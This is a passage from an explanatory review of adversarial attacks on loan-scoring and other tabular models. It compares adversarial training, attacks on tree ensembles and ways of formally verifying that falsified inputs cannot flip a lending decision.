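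The transformer's results are consistent with this inference. After adversarial training with FGSM, it caught 94% of the defaulters whose figures the attack had altered but only 68% of those whose figures were true, so altering the figures made a defaulter more likely to be caught. Without adversarial training, it had caught 76% of the defaulters with true figures.

Some real borrowers who exaggerate their income still repay, so exaggeration is weaker evidence of default than it was in this test. The researchers could check how much this affected the result by altering some of the repaid loans in the same way. If the AUC then fell back to about 0.90, most of the improvement would have come from the altered incomes marking which loans defaulted.

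Logistic regression reached only 0.947 under the same conditions, so the transformer appears to benefit more from adversarial training. But the transformer may just have been better at detecting the mark the attack leaves. DeepFool leaves a less obvious mark because it changes each application differently. When the researchers trained and tested on DeepFool, the transformer scored 0.907 and logistic regression 0.904, about what both models achieved on unaltered applications. These scores are a more believable estimate of what adversarial training can do, and they give neither model a clear advantage.

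Training against one attack also gave little protection against a different kind. The FGSM-trained transformer had an AUC of 0.858 under the salt-and-pepper attack, slightly below the 0.864 of the version without adversarial training. A lender that trains its model only against FGSM could overestimate its protection against applicants who lie in other ways.

The AUC of about 0.90 on honest applications is surprisingly high, since most of the inputs were only weakly related to repayment. The postcode may explain this by leaking information about the outcome that a lender could not have had when deciding. The researchers dropped the date of each loan to prevent such leaks but kept the postcode. If postcodes in this copy of the data nearly reveal who defaulted, any model could score well by using them.

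No direct evidence confirms a leak. The researchers repeated their study on loans from Prosper, another lending platform, using the borrower's state instead of the postcode, and the models ranked borrowers much less accurately. This is consistent with a leak, but the Prosper dataset was also much smaller and covered different borrowers. Retraining the Lending Club models without postcodes would be a better test. If postcodes do leak, the study underestimates the damage from false incomes, because every model could still rely on an input that FGSM did not change. The three models might also look more alike than they would on a lender's own data.

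### Deep networks on five kinds of table

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found far more damage with a stronger attack in *Tabular Bench*. Their Constrained Adaptive Attack combines a gradient method with a genetic algorithm, which, like EvadeML, repeatedly alters examples and selects among them. Both parts try to preserve the relations between inputs, such as how a loan's monthly instalment depends on its amount, interest rate and length.

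They attacked five types of deep network on five datasets. The table gives the range across the five networks, without adversarial training:

| Dataset | Inputs | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 28 | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Phishing web addresses | 63 | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Survival in intensive care | 186 | 72.3–79.8% | 5.3–60.9% |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
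| Malware | 24,222 | 93.0–99.0% | 93.0–97.0% |

These percentages probably count only the class that the attacker wants to disguise, such as loans the model should refuse. One adversarially trained network scored 0.0% on the loans even without an attack. A model that gave every loan the same answer would score either 20% or 80% across both classes, so 0.0% makes sense only if the score counts a single class.

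The malware detectors had by far the most inputs and were the hardest to fool, the opposite of what the image studies might suggest. Most of the detectors' inputs appear in every rule, so an attacker can hardly change one without adjusting many others. The attack also had an L2 limit, and the √d rule predicts no disadvantage from extra inputs when that limit is fixed. These results show that a model on tabular data can have many inputs without being easy to attack, but the datasets differ in too many ways to show that more inputs make a model safer.

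On the loans, the five networks were about equally accurate until the attack:

| Network | No attack | Under attack | Under attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The exception, STG, is a network that selects inputs during training, using gates that open or close at random until it settles on the useful inputs. It was also the most robust network on phishing addresses, but on the intensive-care data it scored 50.3% under attack, behind RLN at 60.9%. STG differs from the other networks in more than its gates, so the comparison can't show that selecting inputs made it robust. Adversarial training did not help STG on the loans, where it reduced accuracy to 15.6% even without an attack.

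A hospital that chose the most accurate network could have chosen the one that did worst under attack. On the intensive-care data, TabNet was the most accurate of the five without an attack, at 79.8%, and the least accurate under attack, at 5.3%. Simonetto and colleagues also found little connection between the two kinds of accuracy when they added artificial cases to the training data and trained the loan models in the ordinary way, with a correlation of only 0.15. After adversarial training the correlation was 0.76, so accuracy without an attack was a better guide to accuracy under attack.

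The benchmark included no logistic regression or scorecard, so it can't show whether a simple model would have done better. Comparing it with the Lending Club study shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Both studies attacked a transformer on Lending Club loans. One transformer still caught 66% of defaulters under FGSM, while the other's accuracy fell to 7.9% under a different attack. The transformers were not identical, and the attacks may have altered different inputs. Still, a bank that had tested its model only with FGSM would have little reason to consider it safe.

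Pretrained networks for tabular data have similar weaknesses. In 2025 Mohamed Djilani and colleagues attacked two of them, TabPFN and TabICL, on financial, medical and security data. Small changes to new cases greatly reduced accuracy, even though the past cases supplied with them stayed the same. Replacing some of those past cases with attacked ones made the networks more robust without changing their weights.

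Djilani and colleagues also used the pretrained networks to craft attacks on other models. Random forests and boosted trees often misclassified the same altered cases that the networks did. An attacker without access to a bank's model but with some similar loan records could therefore use a freely available network as a substitute for it.

### Decision trees and forests

Boosted trees are the most common complicated models in finance, and gradient attacks do not work on them directly. A tree's prediction changes only when an input crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker cannot use it to decide how to change the inputs.

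A tree with zero gradients can still be vulnerable, as can a network that masks its gradients. Suppose a tree refuses applicants who earn less than $50,000. Someone who earns $49,900 needs only $100 more to pass, but FGSM would miss this because the gradient at $49,900 is zero. An attacker who tried a few higher incomes would find it.

In 2016 Alex Kantchelian, Doug Tygar and Anthony Joseph published a method for finding the smallest change to an input that fools a collection of decision trees. It represents the branch taken at each threshold as a yes-or-no variable and uses a standard optimisation program to find the combination that needs the smallest change. On handwritten digits, they found both random forests and boosted trees extremely easy to fool. They then added digits altered to fool the model to the training data in each round of boosting, which made the boosted model harder to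 fool without reducing its accuracy on unaltered digits.

These results show that lacking a useful gradient does not make a model safe. They don't show whether trees are more or less robust than networks in general, because digit images have hundreds of inputs that an attacker can adjust freely, while a boosted loan model may depend mostly on a few inputs that a credit bureau supplies.

### Proving that no attack works

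A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Verification is stronger because it proves that no change to the input within a stated limit can flip a decision. Simple models have a clear advantage in verification.

Suppose an applicant can misstate only income and time in the job, and moving from the worst band to the best adds at most 12 points for income and 9 for time in the job. Nobody who misses the pass mark by more than 21 points can get the loan by lying about these two inputs. The bank can check this for every refusal by subtracting the applicant's score from the pass mark, without simulating any lies. The limit is lower for an applicant already in the top income band, who can gain at most 9 points by lying and so would still be refused if the score was 10 points short.

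The same method works for logistic regression, using the weights of the inputs that an applicant can change. It also works for additive models. For each changeable input, the bank finds the highest point of the input's curve within the permitted range and subtracts the curve's value at the applicant's current input. It then adds up the differences. Because these models add up separate contributions, they can be easy to verify even with dozens of inputs and a curved formula.

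A single decision tree is almost as easy to verify. Each leaf, the end point of a series of branches, corresponds to a set of input ranges, such as an income above $50,000 and no late payments. To verify a refusal, the bank checks how much the applicant's inputs would have to change to reach each leaf that approves the loan. A tree with 20 leaves needs at most 20 checks.

Finding the smallest successful attack is much harder for a collection of trees, because a case lands in one leaf of every tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of leaves. Many are impossible, since an applicant can't be above a given income in one tree and below it in another, but the problem is still NP-complete. Deep networks have a similar difficulty. A ReLU unit is either on or off, so a hundred of them have about 10³⁰ possible patterns. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017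 that verifying networks of this kind is also NP-complete.

Verification software can avoid the full search by calculating a distance within which no attack can succeed. That distance may be much shorter than the distance to the nearest successful attack, so the software may be unable to confirm that a decision is safe even when it is.

Few inputs help a great deal here, provided they are the ones an attacker can change. A boosted model's prediction changes only when an input crosses a threshold. If the trees use 50 thresholds for each input, they divide its range into 51 intervals:

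| Inputs the applicant can change | Combinations to check |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,601 |
| 4 | About 6.8 million |
| 12 | About 3 × 10²⁰ |

If only two inputs can be falsified, a computer can try every possible combination of false values in moments, regardless of how many trees the model has or how many other inputs come from reliable sources. In 2019 Hongge Chen and colleagues proved more generally that when the number of inputs is small and fixed, the time needed to verify a collection of trees exactly grows at a manageable rate as trees are added.

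A bank can make verification easier still by requiring the model to be monotone, so that a higher income, for example, never counts against an applicant. Common software for boosted trees offers this option. If the limit on changes applies to each input separately, the best possible lie is to move every changeable input as far as allowed in the favourable direction, so the bank needs to check only that one altered application. A monotone boosted model with 200 inputs, which nobody could read, can therefore be as easy to verify against such lies as a scorecard.

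A proof of this kind is useful only if its assumptions about what people can change are right. Berg and colleagues studied loan officers who got refused applications approved, partly by reducing the customers' recorded debts. A proof that covered only false incomes would have been mathematically correct but would not have stopped them.
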